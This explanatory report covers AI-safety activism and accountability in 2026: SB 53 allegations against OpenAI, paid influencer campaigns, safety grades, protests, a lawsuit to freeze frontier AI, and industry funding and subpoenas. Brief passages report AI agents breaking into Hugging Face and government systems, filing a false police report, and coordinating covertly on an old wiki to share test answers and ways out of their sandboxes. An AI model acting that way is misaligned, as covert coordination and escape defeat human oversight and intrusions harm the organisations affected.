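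The Midas Project complained that without a published tier, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra has the safeguards the framework requires. But a reader who knew the tier would still not know which safeguards those were, because the framework's chapter on safety mitigations does not assign particular measures to particular tiers. OpenAI says there that it will tailor its measures to a model's abilities and the way it releases the model.

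The public would still have learned something important from the tier. In OpenAI's scheme, a model reaches tier two for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. By September, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Researchers had also discovered that thousands of OpenAI's agents were using an old German wiki to communicate. Over about six weeks, the agents posted some 18,000 messages, exchanging answers and ways around the isolated environments they were supposed to stay in. These episodes gave people good reason to want OpenAI to say which tier Astra belonged in, though they do not show which tier that was.

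Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed. This has little bearing on the allegation, because a company can sincerely support a stricter law and still have broken the existing one.

Neither news report mentioned any action by the state. In November, Ziosi (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 would affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. One such choice is how to treat a framework as flexible as OpenAI's. Other companies could protect themselves with the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" if the attorney general accepted it as a complete defence, but they would have to choose their promises more carefully if he rejected it.

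The allegation remains unproven until a court or the attorney general rules on it. Based on the published record, the Midas Project has identified a real gap in what OpenAI disclosed about loss of control, but its case that every missing tier was a violation is weaker. The money at stake is small. If the state treated each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, or 0.6% of the yearly revenue at which the law's full duties begin.

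### Following the influencers' links

The Midas Project also investigates how the AI industry tries to influence public opinion, and publishes this work on a website called Model Republic. In these investigations, it tries to find out who paid for messages that look spontaneous, and there is often no company promise to check.

Its early evidence came from similarities between posts. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) examined posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a Republican bill to create a review process for exporting advanced chips to America's adversaries. The posts began on 15 January, the day after President Trump formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and many made the same claims. The similarities suggested a common source but did not show who, if anyone, had paid for the posts.

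A later investigation looked at attacks on a Florida bill about data centres. Four of the accounts involved had promoted a film in 2023 as part of a campaign run by Influenceable, a marketing company. The Midas Project had also found that a participant in the earlier campaign against the chip bill recruited for Influenceable. However, Model Republic's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* describes this evidence as "not a smoking gun". People who have done paid work for a company can still hold their own political opinions.

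The November 2026 investigation had better evidence. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, by Philip Dowdell, reported that over 80 influencers on X had "likely" received money to promote a series of mostly pro-industry articles for more than a year. Dowdell believed the influencer marketing company Urban Legend had organised the campaigns.

He traced the links in the posts. A shortened address usually sent the reader's browser to an intermediary, mycreator.studio, before it reached the article. The intermediary address contained one code for the influencer and another for the campaign, which would let someone count the clicks each influencer had produced. Websites often track clicks, but normally the site that receives the reader does the tracking, and here a third party was doing it.

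Several pieces of evidence connect the intermediary to Urban Legend. Many of its links led to pages whose addresses listed "urban_legend" as the visitor's source, and no address listed another source without also listing Urban Legend. In 2022, WIRED identified a different web domain that Urban Legend used, and links from that domain had been passing through mycreator.studio since 2021. In terms archived in December 2023, Urban Legend promised creators fees for "conversions" such as clicks or sign-ups. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of the tracked links also invited followers to become paid influencers through Urban Legend.

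Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* reports that a new redirect domain appeared after the Midas Project sent Urban Legend its findings, and that influencers' new links were using it by the next day. Cybernews took this as an attempt to hide the evidence. Whatever the motive, the timing fits Dowdell's account and makes it more likely that Urban Legend controlled the system.

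Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with links through mycreator.studio, most of them for campaigns unrelated to AI. At least two dozen campaigns concerned AI, and many of these either attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the administration's policy on chips and China. Three of the articles that the AI campaigns promoted took a cautious or pro-safety line, so the clients cannot all have wanted the same thing.

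The evidence becomes thinner as it moves from the links to the people who might have paid for them:

| Claim | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| The posts belonged to organised campaigns | Shared tracking system with codes for influencers and campaigns | Very well |
| Urban Legend ran the system | Its name in link addresses; the same intermediary behind its older links | Well |
| Urban Legend paid the influencers | Its 2023 terms; one influencer's recruiting post | Likely, but no payment records |
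| Build American AI paid for a campaign | One post called itself an advertisement and mentioned the group | Reasonably well for that campaign |
| Innovation Council Action paid for campaigns | Some promoted articles by its senior policy adviser | Suggestive |
| Nvidia paid for campaigns | Some served its commercial interests | Unproven |

Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, the industry super PAC. Innovation Council Action has links to David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump. Both groups can keep their donors secret. According to a press release from The Tech Oversight Project (2026), WIRED had separately reported in the spring that Build American AI was funding influencers on TikTok and Instagram without disclosure. That report makes it more plausible that Build American AI also paid for posts on X, but it is not evidence about any particular post.

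Some of the articles may have been paid for too. Trending Politics filed four of the five pieces it contributed under "Sponsored" or a similar label. Upward News, which sells articles as advertising, ran an unsigned piece praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China. Urban Legend's first link to the piece appeared within two and a half hours of publication.

None of the organisations named offered a defence. Model Republic reports that Urban Legend declined to comment, but TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* says that Urban Legend, Nvidia, Build American AI and Innovation Council Action did not respond. TechRadar also noted that the investigators had found no conclusive evidence of a direct link to Nvidia.

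Press reports then made the findings sound more certain than they were. TechRadar wrote that over 80 influencers were reportedly paid to praise chip exports to China, but that number covered all the AI campaigns. Cybernews stated as fact that two industry groups had paid for everything. Both reported that the influencers had 14 million followers combined, which counts people more than once if they follow several of the influencers and does not measure how many people saw the posts. The Midas Project had written "likely", but it depends on the press to spread its findings and cannot control what reporters leave out.

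The Midas Project's stronger objection is that the payments to influencers were not disclosed. Paying influencers is not in itself the problem, since ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute also fund online creators. Viewers can discount a video's message if they know a campaign group sponsored it, but readers have no reason to discount a post that seems spontaneous. A politician may also mistake several dozen such posts for widespread opposition among voters.

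### Grading companies instead of accusing them

The Future of Life Institute instead monitors companies by giving them letter grades in its AI Safety Index. The institute's staff gather evidence from public documents and a questionnaire they send to the companies. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and existential safety, and the institute averages the results.

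The December 2025 edition covered eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored well below them. As in the summer 2025 edition, no company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling the superintelligence it may build.

A company can receive a low grade without breaking a promise. A developer that has never published a safety framework cannot violate one, but the experts can mark it down for having none. Conversely, OpenAI shared the best overall grade in December 2025, but two months later the Midas Project accused it of breaking the law. Graders can reward a company for making many detailed promises, but watchdogs then have more promises to check.

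A company that wants to avoid accusations of a breach can therefore either behave better or promise less, because companies choose their own rules under SB 53, as Johnston reminded Forlini. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pledge to pause, so it can no longer break it. Grades can discourage companies from promising less, because experts can penalise a framework for being vague even when the company follows every word of it.

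Grades depend more on judgement. Someone has to decide how much weight to give a whistleblower policy relative to a test for biological weapons, and reasonable experts may disagree about what deserves a C. The organisation that chooses the questions also wants superintelligence prohibited, and the panel's independence reduces the risk of bias in the marking more than in the choice of what to mark. A company can dismiss a D as its critics' opinion more easily than it can explain why a document it promised is missing.

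## What have marches, hunger strikes, civil disobedience and lawsuits added?

A company can go on training its next model despite a low grade or a report of its broken promises. Some campaigners have therefore tried to apply stronger pressure by gathering outside the companies' offices, going on hunger strike, blocking doors and asking a judge to order a halt.

These tactics involve different risks and commitments for participants. A lawful march takes an afternoon. A hunger strike can be legal and still damage the striker's health, while people who block an entrance should expect to be arrested. Filing a lawsuit carries no risk of arrest, but it requires lawyers, money and a plaintiff who can show a loss.

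| Tactic | Example | Legal risk | Cost to participants | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco, March 2026 | Low | A few hours | The public, the press and company heads |
| Hunger strike | Guido Reichstadter outside Anthropic, September 2025 | Low if he obstructs nobody | 30 days without food | The company's staff and chief executive |
| Civil disobedience | Protesters at a staff entrance of Anthropic's New York offices, November 2026 | Arrest and possible prosecution | Time in custody, perhaps a criminal record | The company and the press |
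| Lawsuit | Four nonprofits against five AI companies, November 2026 | Dismissal of the case | Legal work and staff time | A judge |

Lawful campaigning can also require large personal sacrifices. Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at the University of Leicester, put her degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI, where her work consists of leafleting, public talks and media campaigns. She told Huck, in *The people fighting back against an AI future*, that she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years and that she cries about it a few times a week.

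### The hunger strikes

In September 2025, Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. On the ninth day he told Futurism that AI companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives", and that they should stop the global race. He fasted for 30 days, and Anthropic continued developing its models.

Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held a shorter hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London that month. They wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that his company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. This was much easier to grant than Reichstadter's request, because Hassabis could agree without changing anything until his competitors stopped.

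According to PauseAI, Hassabis has since supported a pause in principle, which is close to what the London strikers wanted. But other campaigners had been asking him for the same thing, and there is no evidence that the strike influenced him.

A hunger strike works on people who would feel responsible for the striker's suffering. Employees of AI companies are an unusual audience because many already accept that the technology could kill everyone. They mostly dispute whether their own employer should stop first. A hunger strike outside their office may trouble their consciences, but it gives them no new reason to think that a competitor would stop too.

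### The San Francisco marches

Trazzi went on to lead Stop the AI Race. In March 2026 nearly 200 people, including former technology workers, researchers and members of PauseAI, joined its march in San Francisco. Outside Anthropic, they demanded that Dario Amodei publicly commit to pausing AI development. They then took similar demands to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history, though it was smaller than the London march the month before.

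A second march, in July, drew over 200 people and passed the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By then Trazzi's group had a fuller proposal, which Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* describes, citing the San Francisco Chronicle. Under this plan, countries including China would agree to temporarily stop training larger and more capable models. People could keep using existing systems, and researchers would shift to narrower applications and safety.

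One marcher, the AI researcher Aleesa Carbo, told the Chronicle that demonstrations alone might not change anything but could lead people to contact their representatives. That is a realistic expectation for a march of 200 people. Neither march won a commitment to pause. In September, Amodei wrote that the industry should coordinate its pace, but this was days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, a much more obvious prompt than a march six months earlier.

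The group's San Francisco crowds did not grow during the year, even though the summer's break-ins and Coxon's warning had increased PauseAI's recruitment. The group's November rally in the city, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, was smaller than either march, though it was also holding rallies in other cities that day.

### Blockades and arrests

Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on AI that could outdo humans. Members including Reichstadter have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. They call the blockades nonviolent civil disobedience, which means breaking a law openly and accepting the consequences.

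Stop AI wanted to use the criminal case against its arrested protesters to put its argument about extinction before a jury. In November 2025, an investigator from San Francisco's public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman to serve him with a subpoena as a witness in the case. The jury in such a case has to decide whether the defendants unlawfully blocked a door. It would consider the danger of AI only if the judge let the defendants argue that the blockade was necessary to prevent a greater harm, and even an acquittal would not require OpenAI to do anything.

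Activists with other complaints about AI companies have used the same tactic. On 9 November 2026, police arrested five people for blocking an employees' entrance at Anthropic's Manhattan offices, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Climate Defenders, New York Communities for Change and Planet Over Profit took part. They opposed Anthropic's plan to go public at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion because they feared that a collapse in AI companies' value could bring down the wider economy. A stricter share offering might satisfy them, but it would not address the risks of superintelligence.

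### Threats and violence

WIRED reported that in November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI. Stop AI said that he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police that he might be a danger to AI developers. These are the group's allegations, not court findings, but if they are accurate, it acted against one of its own members before anyone at OpenAI was hurt.

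Altman's home was violently attacked in April 2026, and Fortune discussed both PauseAI and Stop AI in its coverage of the aftermath. Stop AI accepts arrest for blocking a door, while PauseAI bans such direct action, but neither group's policy permits an attack on a person or a home.

A policy cannot guarantee how every supporter will behave, especially in groups that anyone can join online. But if someone once belonged to a group or read its messages, that does not show that its leaders knew of a plan or approved of it.

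### The walkout to "Freeze AI"

Irreplaceable organised a much broader protest on 20 October 2026. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had founded the nonprofit that August to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to push for federal legislation, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Irreplaceable called on people to walk out of work or class and demand a freeze on AI development, so that the public and Congress could set rules first.

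Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner groups. Stop the AI Race is one of them, but most had worked on other subjects. These include the nurses' union National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the Women's March, Food & Water Watch, Gen-Z for Change and the consumer group Public Citizen.

Irreplaceable appealed to these groups by campaigning on both extinction and present harms. Its page quotes Coxon, Amodei, Altman and Evan Hubinger on the danger, and accuses AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, harming the climate and watching communities. In San Francisco, protesters outside OpenAI carried signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

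Activists in the walkout rallied in 50 cities and on college campuses. That is a wide spread for an organisation two months old, but the number of cities doesn't show how many people took part. KQED counted only about two dozen people at OpenAI's office, roughly a tenth of the turnout at the July march. The two crowds are not quite comparable, because the walkout was on a Tuesday, when taking part could cost someone a day's pay.

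Irreplaceable compares its campaign with the nuclear freeze movement, which brought a million people to Central Park in New York in June 1982, and says that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". The two governments never adopted the freeze the marchers wanted, and the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983. In 1987, however, the two governments signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. The nuclear campaign is therefore encouraging for people who would accept a partial agreement after several years, but less so for anyone who thinks there are only two years left.

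### The November lawsuit

On 12 November, three weeks after the walkout, Irreplaceable's sister organisation, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, took the demand for a freeze to court. It sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court. Public Citizen, the child safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI joined as plaintiffs. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for them.

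The plaintiffs' 63-page complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which appears in section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code. Despite its name, the law covers much more than competition between businesses. The argument works like this:

1. A court can stop a business practice that is unlawful or unfair, including one that a company only proposes to carry out.
2. A practice can be unlawful because it violates some other law. The plaintiffs say that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as its health or the free use of property.
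3. The companies know about the danger, because their own leaders have described it. In Platkin's words, which Common Dreams quotes, they are causing a nuisance "by knowingly developing and deploying AI systems that pose catastrophic risk".
4. The companies are responsible for what their agents do. California does not let an AI developer defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously.
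5. The court has to act in advance, because no payment afterwards could make up for a catastrophe.

The companies' own statements supply much of the evidence. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reported that two days before the plaintiffs sued, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four. David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official, warned in October that the risks were much larger than the meltdown of a single nuclear power station.

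The plaintiffs also cite harm that has already happened, according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. Their examples include the attack on Hugging Face and other cases in which AI agents broke into private companies' systems, gained access to government databases and submitted a false police report.

They want the judge to forbid each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best model of 12 November 2026. They also want a ban on AI systems that autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI, which would block recursive self-improvement. Companies could keep selling their current products.

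Unlike the pause treaties, the order would set no limit on computing power, so someone would have to decide which of two models is more capable. That is hard when a new model is better at programming but worse at something else. The order also seems to give each company a different limit. Meta would have to stay behind OpenAI, and a Chinese developer could overtake them both.

### Could the plaintiffs win?

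Campaigners had discussed a case like this before. *The ai x risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, written by a non-lawyer, considered laws on reckless endangerment and public nuisance and concluded that the bar for using them seemed "quite high". In September, two months before the nonprofits sued, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that practising lawyers were also doubtful about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe.

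One difficulty under California law is that private plaintiffs have to show they lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling helps them, because it accepted that a doctors' association could sue an insurer after its staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. The AI companies can reply that some of these plaintiffs exist to oppose AI.

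A harder problem is that most of the harm lies in the future. California courts have applied public nuisance law to dangerous products. In 2017, an appeals court largely upheld a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for home use while knowing it was poisonous. But public authorities brought that case, and the paint was already on people's walls.

The Hugging Face attack is real and recent, which helps the plaintiffs, but it supports a narrower order better than the one they want. A judge alarmed by the attack could require secure testing environments or outside inspection without stopping all progress. The commentator Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, similarly finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but the case for this injunction much more difficult.

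Hetzscholdt also thinks the plaintiffs confuse an incomplete understanding of AI with an inability to control it. He points out that nobody can predict the behaviour of aircraft or medicines with complete certainty either, and that people use them because the risks can be managed. But the comparison helps the plaintiffs more than he acknowledges, because aircraft makers and drug companies have to satisfy a regulator before they sell a product, and no American regulator has that power over frontier models.

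The companies will probably argue that this decision belongs to elected politicians, as OpenAI has before. In 2025, a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could demonstrate adequate safety measures. He wrote in the Scientific American article *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that the company called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president.

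In California, the argument would draw on the state's AI safety law, SB 53. The plaintiffs cite a state policy of promoting the safe development of frontier AI. The companies can answer that legislators chose to pursue that aim through disclosure, without giving officials the power to stop a model. California's courts will not use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that legislators have actually permitted. The plaintiffs' best reply is that legislators have not necessarily permitted conduct just because they declined to forbid it.

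Other plaintiffs have asked courts to restrict AI development. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* describes an early attempt, and Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* covers the recent state cases.

| Date | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Restriction they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Anonymous internet users | OpenAI and Microsoft | A temporary freeze on commercial access and development until OpenAI adopts safeguards and an independent council approves uses |
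| 2025 | A Hawaii resident | OpenAI | No products in Hawaii until the company demonstrates safety measures |
| June 2026, widened in September | Florida's attorney general | OpenAI | No new models without outside oversight |
| October 2026 | Eight states | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values |
| November 2026 | Four nonprofits | Five companies | Nothing more capable than current models, and no AI-run AI research |

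The states' cases look more promising. They allege that ChatGPT harmed particular people, including teenagers it coached to hurt themselves, and a state's attorney general does not have to prove harm to an advocacy group's budget. Florida and the eight states would also let development continue under conditions, which a judge could order more easily than a complete freeze. However, the cases cover only OpenAI. After Florida asked for outside oversight, OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company would work with states on rules for the entire industry, "not just one company".

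He also said that OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. That makes an order seem less drastic, since the company has survived a voluntary pause. OpenAI's lawyers could also use the pause to argue that no order is needed, although OpenAI can end it whenever it decides the safeguards are good enough.

In mid-November the nonprofits' case was still at its first stage, and the judge had not ruled on the freeze. Meta had declined to comment, and the other four companies had not immediately responded to reporters. If the companies ask the judge to dismiss the case and the judge refuses, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents and question executives under oath. They might then learn which tests a company ran and what it concluded. The Midas Project can only infer this from published system cards.

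## Who funds the groups, and how have AI companies pushed back?

Opponents have questioned who pays for the groups' lawsuits, lobbyists and television advertising. OpenAI has used a court case to ask several nonprofits who funds them. AI investors have also spent tens of millions of dollars on elections to keep regulation light.

### The donors

Much of the money has come from people who got rich in technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that over the past decade such donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Their grants also helped produce a pool of people who now work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

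Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gives through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has funded the Center for AI Safety and other groups. Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and also supports ControlAI. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency that it valued at about $665 million. That was the paper value of a volatile asset, not a yearly budget, but the gift helps to explain how the institute could plan an $8 million advertising campaign in the same year that PauseAI nearly ran out of money.

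Some groups also fund others. Encode has received funding from the Future of Life Institute, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news. A list of a group's direct donors may therefore not show who originally gave the money.

### Do the donors create the alarm, or soften it?

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blames the public's dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and believes that alarm about AI exists because rich people paid for it.

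Donors have certainly paid to spread fear of extinction from AI, funding research institutes, fellowships, advertisements and videos. But donors can also pay to publicise a real danger, so Sacks would need more evidence than their spending. Private messages in which campaigners admitted to exaggerating for a donor would support him, as would polls showing that fear of extinction rose only where the groups had advertised.

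The available evidence on public opinion suggests that donors did not manufacture the public's hostility. The Seismic Foundation found that people rank existential risk lowest among their worries about AI, below jobs and human relationships. If donors had created the hostility, existential risk would presumably rank higher, because it is the danger they spent most to publicise. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute points to the range of people who now want action, from the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck to Bernie Sanders. This range shows widespread discontent with AI companies, though many of these allies don't share the institute's fear of extinction.

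Sacks could make a better argument about the experts. Campaigners often cite insiders such as Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger as proof that fears about AI don't depend on the campaigners' funding. But some insiders entered AI companies through programmes that the campaigners' donors funded, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. This doesn't mean they are insincere or wrong.

After someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in April 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The incident gives campaigners a reason to be careful about how they discuss extinction, but it has no bearing on whether donors invented the danger.

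The opposite charge is that donors make the movement too gentle with AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, so they could lose money if governments halted frontier AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and prominent critic of the company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates' warnings are not meant to help AI companies. But he sees "a real risk" that many in the movement are "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them badly.

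This charge would have strong evidence behind it if a group had weakened its demands after receiving a grant, or had excused Anthropic for something it condemned at OpenAI. ControlAI, which Tallinn supports, is a counterexample because it wants a ban on superintelligence that would probably destroy much of the value of any stake in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, also wants a ban.

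Donors can still shape a movement without giving orders, by choosing whom to fund. Groups that write moderate bills have had professional staff for years, while PauseAI has had to appeal for enough money to keep its executive team. This pattern fits Kokotajlo's worry, but it also fits the more innocent explanation that donors doubt whether marches work. Coefficient Giving declined to comment to the Inquirer, and Tallinn did not respond. Anthropic said that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

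For some groups, the evidence so far makes it more plausible that funding softened their positions than that it manufactured them. Judging this requires knowing which groups went without money, and funders rarely explain publicly whom they turned down and why.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and later sued the company for abandoning its original mission. In a US lawsuit, each side can send subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to outsiders who may have evidence. OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of the groups attacking its restructuring plan, and used subpoenas to find out.

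NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it by mid-October 2025. Besides the Midas Project and Encode, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* listed the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

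The requests went beyond Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff served him at home with a demand for his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also asked who funded Encode and whether it had been in contact with Musk. Tyler Johnston said the Midas Project had to produce its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He later said OpenAI wanted every text message and document in any way connected to its restructuring, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*.

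Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas. He said Encode had taken Musk's side early in the dispute, which made it part of the wider case, and that OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or links to competitors. He added that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin and that sending a sheriff was standard procedure. He also denied that the company had opposed SB 53, saying it had only suggested ways to harmonise the bill with other standards. But Calvin said OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to "gut" the bill by exempting companies that worked with the federal government on evaluating their models.

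Both recipients denied taking Musk's money. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode, had never spoken to it and had nothing to do with SB 53. Johnston joked that he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

Kwon had some grounds for asking. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, and MEXC notes that Musk is an adviser to the Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's funders. Kwon also said the Midas Project had suddenly appeared around the time Musk sued. Johnston replied that it had existed for 19 months, which would mean it formed in about March 2024, close to when Musk first sued OpenAI at the end of February. But the group and the lawsuit could both have been reactions to OpenAI, and Kwon produced no evidence of a payment linking them.

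The breadth of the requests is harder to defend. OpenAI could have asked only for records of donations and contacts with Musk. Messages about the restructuring at least concerned the subject of the lawsuit, but Calvin's messages to a legislator about a state safety bill would reveal little about Musk unless he was involved in writing the bill. Searching through all this would take a small nonprofit's staff away from its campaigns, and sources inside a company may stop talking to a group that might have to hand over their names.

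Johnston suspected that the timing was deliberate. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were about to decide on OpenAI's restructuring, and he thought the company might be trying to overwhelm its critics with paperwork during those weeks. But OpenAI also faced a lawsuit over the restructuring, which would have given it ordinary legal reasons to collect evidence then, so the timing doesn't show what its motive was.

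In late August 2025, a federal magistrate judge blocked OpenAI, for the time being, from seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The ruling affected the nonprofits' position indirectly, because OpenAI had asked them for documents about Meta as well as Musk, according to a San Francisco Standard report relayed by Gizmodo. It did not establish whether a nonprofit had to give OpenAI its correspondence about SB 53.

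Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project after seeing news reports that linked it to the lawsuit. He said that making an organisation uninsurable would be another way to limit its speech. The Midas Project kept working, and a few months later it made its first allegation against OpenAI under SB 53.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticised the company, writing that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but warned against tactics that would make OpenAI "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He said that abuses of power grow out of small borderline choices that nobody challenges.

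### Two networks of super PACs

AI money entered American elections on a large scale in August 2025, when the super PAC Leading the Future launched. It supports light regulation and national rules that would override state AI laws. It funds Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. In October 2026, a fourth committee, Building the Future, began supporting candidates who favour data centres.

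The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation. The network also has one super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values.

Each network also includes a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. A super PAC has to name its donors, but this kind of nonprofit can keep them secret as long as election work is not its main activity. Leading the Future's nonprofit is Build American AI, which the Midas Project has linked to paid influencers. Public First's is Public First Action.

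Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. In its official filings, the main super PAC reported receipts of $50.3 million for that period, of which it spent $11 million (Leading the Future, 2026). NOTUS reported that the larger figure also included affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. By the end of March 2026, the main super PAC had raised $75.5 million, $75 million of it from four people, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each.

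OpenAI says it is independent of the network. The filings show no donations from the company itself, but its president was one of the largest donors. OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane, reportedly helped to conceive the group (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026).

In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, the Campaign Legal Center (2026), an election-finance watchdog, alleged that two groups in the network, Think Big and American Mission, had unlawfully concealed who was really being paid for their campaign work. The main donors' names were already public.

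### What Anthropic's donation paid for

In February 2026, Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, saying it did not "want to sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* described the gift as help for candidates, as did most other news reports.

Anthropic had barred the nonprofit Public First from using its donation to influence federal elections, but neither disclosed this until a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argued that the misunderstanding had helped Public First, because politicians and potential donors had assumed that a very rich company was backing its campaigns.

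The restriction mattered less than it seemed, partly because the line between educating voters and influencing elections is blurred. For example, Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement didn't tell anyone how to vote, so it did not necessarily count as political activity under tax law.

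The restricted gift could also allow more election spending. Lawyers usually take the tax rule to mean that less than half of such a nonprofit's spending can be political. If Public First Action spent an extra $20 million on education, it could spend up to about $20 million more on elections, using money from other donors.

By late June, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given nothing since February, but other donors had. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic, which suggests that the company made a second gift about as large as its first.

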